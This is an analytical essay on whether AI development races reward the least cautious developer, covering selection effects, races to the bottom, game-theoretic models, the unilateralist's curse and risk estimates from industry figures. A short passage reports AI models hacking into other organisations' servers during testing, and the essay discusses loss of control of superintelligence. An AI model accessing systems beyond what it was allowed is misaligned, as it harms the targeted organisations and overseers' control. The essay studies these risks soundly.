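# The argument that AI races are won by the least cautious developer

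## What the claim says and what it assumes

In an AI race, several companies, or governments and the companies they back, compete to be the first to deploy a much more powerful AI system. Many people who study these races fear that they favour developers that neglect safety. Safety work takes time and money, so a developer that skips it should finish sooner, and the system that matters most would then come from the least careful developer.

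The prize for coming first is partly commercial. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, mentions market share, access to the best staff and data, and the chance to set an industry's standards. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the leading developers have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. For governments, the prize is power over other governments. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat it as a key question whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals. Winning therefore means being the first to deploy a system good enough to secure either kind of prize. A race has high decisiveness if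 even a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

Only the winner gets the prize, but if its system escapes human control, everyone suffers, including the losing developers and people who never entered the race.

Caution is the time, effort and performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe before deploying it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes examples of this work in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), use classifiers to block dangerous uses, monitor what AI systems do inside the company, and check whether a model's behaviour fits the goals its developers intended (alignment). Delaying a release until this work is finished also counts as caution.

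In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways in which caution can make a developer lose the lead. First, a control mechanism might need six more months of work after the rest of the AI is running. In a close race, a team that spends those months may hand the lead to "some other less careful developer". Second, the safe version of a system might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, in which case the careful team loses on performance. Both are forms of the safety-speed trade-off, the assumption that more caution makes a developer slower or its system weaker. Modellers often build this assumption into their models. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, has safe developers pay a cost *c* > 0 and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move at speed *s* > 1, where *s* is assumed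 rather than measured. If safety work also makes a developer faster or its product better (known as complementarity), the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the least cautious developer to win.

### Three separate claims

Suppose that equally strong cyclists are descending a mountain, and each brakes as much as their nerves require, ignoring the others. The one who brakes least gets to the bottom first, provided they stay on the road. The winner is less cautious than the average competitor because lack of caution helped them win. This is the selection effect, and it occurs even though no cyclist became less careful during the race.

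In a race to the bottom, all competitors lower their caution in response to one another, whoever wins. Suppose two haulage firms have the same customers. One shortens its drivers' rest breaks and lowers its prices, and the other follows. A year later, each has the same share of the trade as before, and both have tired drivers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the same pattern among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like "while maintaining similar relative positions in the race". There is no selection effect here, because whichever firm comes out ahead was no more careless than the other.

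In a catch-up gamble, a trailing AI project chooses a riskier system because a safe one would almost certainly lose. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner, which would be foolish at nil–nil, because losing by two is hardly worse than losing by one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that volunteers who lagged in a laboratory race showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. But most goalkeepers who go forward do not score, and when a trailing project's gamble fails, the more cautious project wins. The gamble also doesn't require a race to the bottom, since the leading project may not change its behaviour at all.

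The two claims can even conflict. If a race to the bottom runs its full course, every competitor ends up equally careless, and there is no difference in caution left for selection to act on. The claims also need different evidence. Testing the selection effect requires comparing the winner with the rest of the field at the same moment, while testing the race to the bottom requires comparing the whole field with its own past. It would be alarming if every developer halved its testing time, but nobody could tell from that which developer was going to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment, presents a model in which the most capable team wins. It is a theory of why teams skimp on safety, and writers who cite it for the claim that carelessness wins are citing it incorrectly.

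### Who makes the claim, and in what words

Rendall and colleagues wrote their paper to warn the United States against racing China to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They list three dangers: a rival might overtake, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. In discussing loss of control, they write that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" and that "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first."

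The paper makes the other two claims nearby. It says that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive "otherwise responsible actors to cut corners", which is a race to the bottom. It also quotes a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang on officials who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival, which is close to the catch-up gamble. Which of these claims is true matters little for the paper's advice not to race, but it matters a lot for predicting who would win. The paper gives little support on that point. Its sentence about throwing safety out of the window uses the word "may", and the footnote cites earlier arguments, including Bostrom's.

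The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general-purpose AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Bostrom had already observed that a large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. But he was describing teams with nearly the best technology available, and the survey's count does not show how many of the 72 programmes were near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time.

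Developers make the claim about themselves. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company returned to the point in its June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". Constellation Research reproduces the passage in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*.

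Anthropic is not neutral about this argument, which concludes that Anthropic should not stop alone. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical public three-month pause that outsiders could verify. The writer thinks the pause would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chiefs have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and that less careful rivals could not catch up much in so short a time, but admits that this is highly speculative. One commenter thought a company could try this only once, with a very low chance that the pause would spread.

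Much of what people in the industry said in 2026 is about the race to the bottom instead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, because no single lab could risk slowing down alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He was accusing both companies, not predicting that the less responsible one would win.

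### An argument in four premises

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the selection effect in nearly pure form. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Its premises, slightly shortened, are these:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
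2. Cautious labs, which hold to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless labs.
3. Reckless labs are more likely than cautious ones to kill us all.
4. Without a strong advocacy and policy movement, cautious labs will adopt more of the standards that safety research produces than reckless labs will.

According to the argument, if researchers keep showing the need for new safeguards and no government requires them, cautious labs will adopt them and slow down while reckless labs carry on. Once a gap opens, investors move their money to the leading labs, and those labs use their better models to help build still better ones, until the cautious labs are "virtually obsolete". On this view, with less safety research the cautious labs would have stayed close enough for a lucky breakthrough to put one of them ahead. The proposed remedy is to spend more on lobbying and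 policy, so that governments impose the same checks on every lab and fine those that evade them.

In this argument, the cautious labs become more cautious and no lab becomes less so, which means average caution rises even as a more reckless lab takes the lead. The argument needs all four premises. Without the first, for instance, a cautious lab might trail, but falling behind would not cause it to fall further behind.

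Premise 2, which the author calls "perhaps the weakest", is the safety-speed trade-off. The author defends it by arguing that safety checks use up computing power, that a failed check can mean slow and difficult retraining, that investors may prefer labs which spend on capabilities, and that scrupulous labs turn down profitable contracts. The author's example of the last point is Anthropic's dispute with the American government. Four of the post's five caveats also question this premise. Investors might prefer safe labs, because a public failure would frighten other investors away. An unsafe lab might have an accident that set it back further than any amount of testing. Safety testing might become cheap, or business customers might pay extra for a supplier that does not leak their data. The author replies to some of these caveats that investors who cared about safety would already be funding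 it, and that a dangerous system might hide its faults until too late. These replies are conjectures, as are the caveats. The fifth caveat, that even the worst labs may pick up some of the research, concerns Premise 4.

The post's only observation about which labs are ahead counts against its argument. The post says that capabilities "are similar across the top labs despite their safety differences", but that nobody should expect this to continue without strong evidence. That seems to put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Someone who predicts that careless labs will pull ahead needs to explain why they haven't started to.

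### Equilibrium and enmity

Two ideas from game theory do much of the work in formal versions of these arguments. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI systems, includes a convenient example. Two invented companies, NovaMind and Chronos AI, are about to release software that will run power grids and route payments. Each can delay to finish its alignment work or rush. If both delay, they probably split the market with safer products. If one rushes alone, it takes nearly all the business, the best result for the company that rushed and the worst for the other. Suppose that when both rush they split the market with unsafe products, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), NovaMind's score first:

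| | Chronos delays | Chronos rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **NovaMind delays** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **NovaMind rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

NovaMind does better to rush whether Chronos delays (4 against 3) or rushes (2 against 1). Chronos faces the same choice, so both rush even though neither is more reckless than the other, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Axios headline refers to.

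The result depends on how losing compares with disaster. Suppose that two rushed systems would almost certainly cause a disaster, and score that outcome 0 for both companies. NovaMind would now rather lose to a rushing rival (1) than rush as well (0), and in equilibrium exactly one company rushes.

Enmity measures that comparison on a scale from 0, where a rival's safe victory is no loss to a competitor, to 1, where it is as bad as a shared disaster. Suppose a project values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity. Suppose also that if the project is careful, the rival wins safely, and if it is careless, it wins the race but causes a disaster with probability *d*. Care is then worth 1 − *e* and carelessness 1 − *d*, so carelessness is the better choice for the project whenever *d* is smaller than *e*. This calculation leaves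 out harm to people outside the race. A project with an enmity of 0.05 should refuse any risk of disaster above 5%, while one with an enmity of 0.6 would accept a risk of up to 60%.

### Why states are the hard case

Governments talk as if their enmity were high. Curi and colleagues report that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said of China in September 2026, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Taken at face value, that implies an enmity close to 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall, would imply an enmity above 1 if meant literally.

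Companies in one country also share a government that can impose one standard on them all, and courts that can make them pay for the harm they cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems as reasons why competition does not always reduce safety. The United States and China have no such authority over them. Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but find this "challenging outside the bounds of the sovereign state". A treaty would have to be verifiable, and it is doubtful that either government would accept the inspections. Bessent drew the usual conclusion: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

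He may not have been right about China. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls on exports of advanced chips, which would be odd if it were in a race. They worry that talk of a race could still start one, because China may feel compelled to join. Yet even bitter rivals have reason to want each other's systems to be safe, since no state gains when another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

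## How a difference in caution decides who finishes first

Talk of a race may make both sides less careful. To isolate the selection effect, suppose instead that every project sets its level of caution in advance and keeps to it whatever its rivals do, like the cyclists who brake only as much as they need to feel safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple scoring rule. Each project has a capability, which can stand for its talent, computing power and luck, and a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the project with the highest score deploys first. Capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *m*. The chance that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution. In the paper, projects adjust their caution in response to one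 another, but the same rule works with caution fixed.

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate for any real developer. A careful project has caution 0.9 and a careless one has 0.5, a difference *d* of 0.4. The careful project wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.4. Picture a square with sides of length *m*, where the distance across is the careful project's capability, the distance up is the careless project's, and every point is equally likely. The points where the careful project wins fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length *m* − *d*. Its share of the square is (1 − *d*/*m*)²/2, so as long as *d* is no larger than *m*,

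chance that the careless project wins = 1 − (1 − *d*/*m*)²/2

The less cautious developer has an 82% chance of winning with *m* = 1 and about a 60% chance with *m* = 4. The overall risk of disaster is then about 43% in the first case (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.1) and 34% in the second. It would be 30% if a coin toss decided the winner.

Selection therefore adds 13 percentage points of risk when *m* = 1 and 4 points when *m* = 4. With these two projects it could never add more than 20 points, because the risk is only 50% even if the careless project is certain to win. A race to the bottom can push the risk above 50%. If both projects cut their caution to 0.3, the risk is 70% whichever wins.

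These figures also depend on the assumption that only the winner's system matters. If both projects eventually deploy, and their systems fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, whichever project finishes first. The finishing order affects the danger only if winning lets one project stop the other or change what it does.

### When the careful project starts ahead

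If the careful project has a head start of 0.6, it adds that amount to its capability. With *m* = 1, caution sets the project back as much as before, but the head start more than makes up for it. The careless project now wins only if its draw beats the careful one's by more than 0.2, which happens 32% of the time. The risk of disaster falls to about 23%, lower than with the coin toss.

| *m* | Careless project wins, level start | Risk of disaster | Careless project wins, careful one 0.6 ahead | Risk of disaster |
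|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 34% | 45% | 28% |
| 1 | 82% | 43% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 49% | 18% | 17% |

A small *m* means that the projects are closely matched apart from their caution and any head start. If they start level, a smaller *m* favours the less cautious project. With the head start, a smaller *m* helps the more cautious project instead, because luck is less likely to overturn its lead. In both cases, it helps the project that is ahead after the effect of each project's caution is counted.

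According to Bostrom, a large coalition that is well ahead in technology or computing power can run a safe system that performs worse than an unsafe one and still stay in front. It might need to accept the weaker performance only until researchers find safety methods that reduce performance less. It could also use the time to arrange enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching more efficient but less desirable systems.

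Bostrom also explains that *m* would be smaller if developers published their algorithms, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. Openness would therefore strengthen the selection effect, unless the careful developers happened to have more computing power.

According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would allow it to "cash in" part of that lead for extra work on alignment. They reply that he assumed an American government that cared about safety, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. This objection matters greatly in the example, where the careless project wins every time if it gets the head start of 0.6 and *m* = 1.

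### Four conditions for the effect

The careless project's advantage depends on four conditions:

1. Caution costs speed or performance.
2. That cost is large next to the other differences between projects, such as talent and computing power.
3. Caution does not go together with capability.
4. Rivals do not adjust their caution to one another.

If caution doesn't slow a developer down, capability alone decides the race. Each project wins half the time and the risk is 30%, as with the coin toss. If safety work makes a developer faster, so that caution adds to the score instead of reducing it, the careful project wins 82% of the time and the risk falls to about 17%.

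The amount that caution takes off the score matters only in proportion to *m*. If each unit of caution took off a quarter as much, the careless project's chance of winning would fall from 82% to about 60%, just as it does when *m* rises from 1 to 4. Safety methods that lower the score less therefore weaken selection for carelessness, even if nobody becomes more careful. Anything that makes the projects more unequal in other ways also weakens it. A developer with twice its rival's computing power may spend months on testing and still finish first, and one with a weak team may lose even if it skips every test.

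The head start shows what can happen when the careful project is also the more capable one. A rich company, for instance, might be able to afford both more computers and more safety staff. If the best-funded projects were instead the most reckless, selection for recklessness would be stronger than the formula implies.

Under the scoring rule, a careful project that ties with a careless one must have 0.4 more capability, because safety lowers its score by 0.4 more. So if the leading companies have similar models despite different safety standards, either caution barely slows them down or the careful ones are better at building AI, and we can't tell which from the tie alone.

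When rivals adjust their caution in response to each other, the selection effect can disappear while the danger grows. Suppose the careful project sees that it will probably lose and cuts its caution to 0.5. Each project now wins half the time, and the winner is no more careless than the loser, but the risk of disaster rises from 43% to 50%. In some models, adjustment removes every difference in caution. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses one in which all the players end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently.

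Developers are most likely to keep the same level of caution when a law or charter binds them, when they cannot see what their rivals are doing, or when the race ends before they can change course. None of these seems a safe assumption over several years of public competition, so I expect the fixed-caution figures to describe the last few months of a race better than the whole race.

### Why more competitors strengthen the effect

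If caution stays fixed, adding competitors usually makes a careless winner more likely. When *m* is again 1 and there are equal numbers of careful and careless projects, a careless project wins 82% of the time with one of each, 88% with two of each, and 97% with five of each. A careful project can beat a single careless rival if that rival happens to be weak, but five careless rivals are unlikely to all be weak. With five of each, the most capable project of each kind will probably be close to the maximum capability, so the difference in caution decides the winner.

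A lone careless project also does well against careful ones. It wins half the time against nine of them, when an equal share would be 10%. Its chance of winning never drops below 40%, however many careful rivals enter, because 40% of the time its capability is above 0.6. That puts its score above 0.1, the maximum for a careful project.

A larger field is also more likely to contain a careless project, as Bostrom observed. If one developer in ten would go ahead without safeguards, a field of three has a 27% chance of including at least one, and a field of ten has a 65% chance. The field includes only developers near the frontier.

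The figures for larger fields depend on capability having a ceiling. If a rare breakthrough could instead put one project far ahead of all the others, every new competitor would add another chance of a breakthrough, and a lead of that size would far outweigh a 0.4 difference in caution. With enough projects of each kind, the two kinds would become closer to equally likely to win. Bostrom suggests that access to algorithmic breakthroughs would be more uneven and depend more on chance if developers kept their research secret. Extra competitors should therefore strengthen selection more where developers share their methods than where each hopes for a secret discovery.

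Economists have studied a similar question about patent races. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) examines the old conjecture that contests with a single winner lead to the survival of risk-takers. In its main model, each player inherits a fixed type, which determines the lottery from which the player draws a result. Players meet in random groups. The player with the highest result in each group has offspring of the same type, and the losers have none.

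The conjecture fails in small groups. In one of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, a steady type always gets 1, while a gambler gets 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1, but the steady player wins two out of three contests between them. Gamblers do better in larger groups. Against four steady players, a gambler still wins a third of the time, which is more than an equal share of a fifth. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups evolution selects the type with the best extreme outcomes. Their results are weaker when the whole population competes in one contest, which is closer to a worldwide AI race.

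Under the scoring rule, skipping safety work raises the careless project's score for certain, and the gamble is over what its system does after it has won. Its possible scores are those of the careful project with 0.4 added to each. Dekel and Scotchmer show that a type with this kind of uniform advantage wins more than its share in groups of any size. Their doubts apply to a different kind of carelessness, which makes a project's progress more erratic without making it faster on average. That kind helps in a crowded field but may not help in a contest between two.

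Some claims about the number of competitors sound like this argument but depend on firms adjusting to their rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda, one of the researchers behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, as saying "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". In that paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. This is a race to the bottom, in which every firm becomes less cautious, rather than selection of the least cautious firm. In Polborn's model, extra players reduce recklessness, so adding competitors can make firms either more or less cautious once they adjust to each other.

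### The argument in strategic writing

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made an early and explicit version of the selection argument about states. They considered an arms race to build AI that could rapidly design its own successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. They wrote that powers with "cavalier attitudes regarding risk would be more likely to take the lead", and said the same of powers with the most optimistic estimates of the danger.

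There are good reasons to think that caution would slow a developer down. With more computing power, AI systems could work much faster than people or run as many copies. Research would accelerate, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. Systems making decisions at that pace would also need very general methods of reasoning, which are harder to predict and constrain. A careful state would have to hold its systems back to a pace its staff could follow. If AI were doing most of the research, that could slow the state far more than running a few extra tests before release.

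The delay caused by caution may not be large compared with the other differences between states. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. They use these gaps to ask whether one state could reach an intelligence explosion months or years before its rivals. A state with a four-year lead could spend six months on safety, the figure in Bostrom's example, and still come first by a wide margin. The gaps might well be shorter for AI. The nuclear gaps were themselves shorter than they would otherwise have been, because Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

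Shulman and Armstrong also argue that a lag of a few months could leave a state many technological generations behind. That raises the value of winning, but it makes the careless state more likely to win only if the race is already close. The prediction also depends on careless states being about as good at AI as careful ones.

The assumption that rivals do not adjust fits their argument worst, because they describe the race as a collective action problem and doubt that it would permit careful development. If they are right, the careful states would cut corners too, and the cavalier ones would lose some or all of their advantage. In the formal model, the risk therefore depends on the number of competitors, how much development times vary by chance, how much speed competitors gain by taking more risk, and how strongly they prefer that safe AI comes first.

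Anthropic has warned that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the fixed-caution case, because it assumes that one company stops and nobody else reacts. Whether the prediction holds depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the company's lead, and on how close the developers with the weakest protections are to the frontier. Anthropic also doesn't treat its own caution as fixed. It has promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations for the industry only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

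## How the most optimistic project comes to move first

Two projects can consider disaster equally bad and still act differently because they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose every project would deploy its AI only if it estimated the risk of disaster at below 10%. Nobody knows the true risk, so each project relies on its own estimate. The project with the lowest estimate will tend to deploy first, and the lowest of several estimates is usually too low.

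Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member relies on their own judgement about whether it would do good. The larger the group, the more likely somebody misjudges badly enough to act. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

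Everyone in the model wants what is best for the whole group. Nobody is reckless, and errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

### Five projects and a 20% risk

Suppose the true risk is 20%, so that by their shared standard none of the projects should deploy. Each project's estimate is 20% plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A project deploys by mistake if its estimate falls below 10%, and the probability of that, *p*, is 16%. Five independent projects all avoid the mistake with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one deploys. For *N* projects,

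chance that at least one deploys = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Projects | Chance that at least one deploys | Lowest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 5 | 58% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 5% |

Each project's estimate of the risk is right on average, but the estimates that lead to deployment are too low. A project deploys only if it underestimates the risk by at least 10 percentage points, and the estimates of projects that deploy average about 5%, a quarter of the true risk. A project that is alone in wanting to deploy should therefore suspect its own estimate, even if it can't find anything wrong with it.

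The same errors also affect when projects deploy. Suppose safety research lowers the true risk by one percentage point a month while each project's error stays the same. A project that estimated the risk correctly would deploy when it reached 10%. The most optimistic of five projects underestimates the risk by about 12 points on average, so it would deploy about a year earlier, when the true risk was still about 22%.

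Having more projects is an advantage if the technology is safe enough to deploy. With a true risk of 5%, deploying would be right by the shared standard, but a single project would hold back 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for all five projects together.

The assumption that errors are unbiased is generous to companies that profit from deploying. If the hope of profit lowered every risk estimate by 5 percentage points, the chance that at least one of the five would deploy at a true risk of 20% would rise from 58% to 84%.

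### The winner's curse

Auctions have a similar problem. Several companies might bid for the right to drill in an oil field without knowing how much oil it holds. The company that overestimates the field most will probably bid the most, win, and pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. To allow for it, a sensible bidder considers what the field is likely to be worth if every other company values it less, and bids below its own estimate.

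Bostrom and colleagues show that members of a group could protect themselves in the same way. A project would ask how dangerous its system is likely to be if every rival's estimate is higher than its own. They calculate how strict a project should be when the projects' initial uncertainty about the true value is as wide as their errors. In the example's terms, the projects start out thinking that the risk is probably within 10 points of 10%. Each project should then deploy only if its estimate is below about 5% when there are two projects, or zero when there are four. At a true risk of 20%, this stricter rule cuts the chance that at least one of the four deploys from 50% to 9%.

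Companies may be able to correct for their own optimism. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But an AI developer that underestimates the danger imposes most of the harm on other people and may not get a second attempt, whereas a bidder that overpays loses its own money and can do better at the next auction.

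### Learning from rivals' restraint

The same post points out that the curse depends on people acting on their first impressions. Suppose five scientists could each publish a possibly dangerous paper. They start with no view, and each one's impression of whether publication would do good is 75% likely to be correct. One of them has a favourable impression. Her decision matters only if the other four stay silent, and if they are following their impressions, their silence means that all four impressions are unfavourable. One favourable impression against four unfavourable ones leaves a 4% chance that publication would do good, so she should stay silent too.

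But if everyone reasons like this, they all stay silent whatever they think, and nobody can learn anything about the paper from their silence. The post's solution is an equilibrium in which scientists who favour publication publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, each of those in favour publishes about 15% of the time. The post's formulas imply that a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would let it through less than 2% of the time.

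In an AI race, restraint is harder to interpret. A rival that hasn't deployed its system may think the system is too dangerous, or may not have finished building it. A company that wants to look close to winning has little reason to say which is true.

AI developers also see much of the same evidence, so their judgements are not independent. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had hacked into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Every developer could learn from all of these incidents.

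Shared evidence makes a lone optimist less likely. If half the variance in the five projects' estimates comes from an error they all share, the chance that at least one deploys falls from 58% to 41%. If they share the whole error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single project. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. A majority of the five would wrongly favour deployment 3% of the time if their errors were independent, and 11% of the time if half the variance were shared. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so that the large majority reflects only one person's judgement.

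### Remedies, and why a race weakens them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become just reluctant enough to cancel the bias. They might pool their evidence and arguments, or adjust their own estimates as a careful bidder does. They could also keep their opinions but let the group decide, by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote among those able to act. If a vote is impossible, each person could act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the example, this rule would bring the chance of deployment back down from 58% to 16%.

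Scientists have paused research before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium lasted until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

The model's assumption that the step has the same value whoever takes it is false in a race. A project that defers to the group may lose to a rival. If fear of losing made each of the five projects accept a risk of up to 20% instead of 10%, there would be a 97% chance that at least one deployed.

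The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project followed. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so his decision to speak was also based on a mistaken estimate of a rival.

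Voting is also harder in a race. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They also note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who stopped developing the technology because they thought it was a bad idea. In AI, a company that gave up building frontier models for that reason would have no vote, while its less worried rivals would. Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem between countries either, since the country that views the technology most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

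The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block a plan. If a pause in AI development requires every leading developer to agree, the one that sees the least danger can stop it. The same optimism could therefore lead a project both to deploy first and to prevent a pause.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good, and that conformity would slow progress in most fields. Bostrom and colleagues partly accept this account of history, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often catch mistakes before they do much harm. For example, a researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate because later trials are designed to find side effects. He thinks the curse matters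 most for new technologies, weakly regulated areas and rare but extreme disasters, and he puts future AI in all three groups. The objection is good in general, but it is weakest where a mistake would be permanent.

### Disagreement among developers and governments

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to the AI race between the United States and China. They argue that even actors who try to behave responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Strictly speaking, the curse selects the least worried actor, who may be willing to give up as much for safety as anyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name for a nearly opposite effect, in which the actors most worried about a rival's weak safety measures race fastest.

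Public estimates of the danger differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 17 September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%.

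Others in the industry see little or no danger. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 1 October 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, though he considers concerns about AI safety legitimate (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

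Executives at the same company can disagree about the risk. In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that competition would push companies to make their models safe without an industry-wide slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraints. He also rejected the idea of a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). When a company is divided like this, a release depends on the risk estimate of whoever can approve it.

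Governments have sounded more optimistic than the developers warning about AI. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that both the Chinese authorities and the American president dismissed those warnings as fearmongering in September 2026. If they believe what they said, a state-backed project might deploy a system that a worried company would hold back.

None of these figures can directly replace the estimates in the example, because extinction within a decade, the world ending in 2030 and things going very badly are different events. The numbers are also rough. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Google DeepMind co-founder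 Shane Legg once answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about extinction soon after human-level AI. Errors as large as the 10 points in the example are therefore easy to believe.

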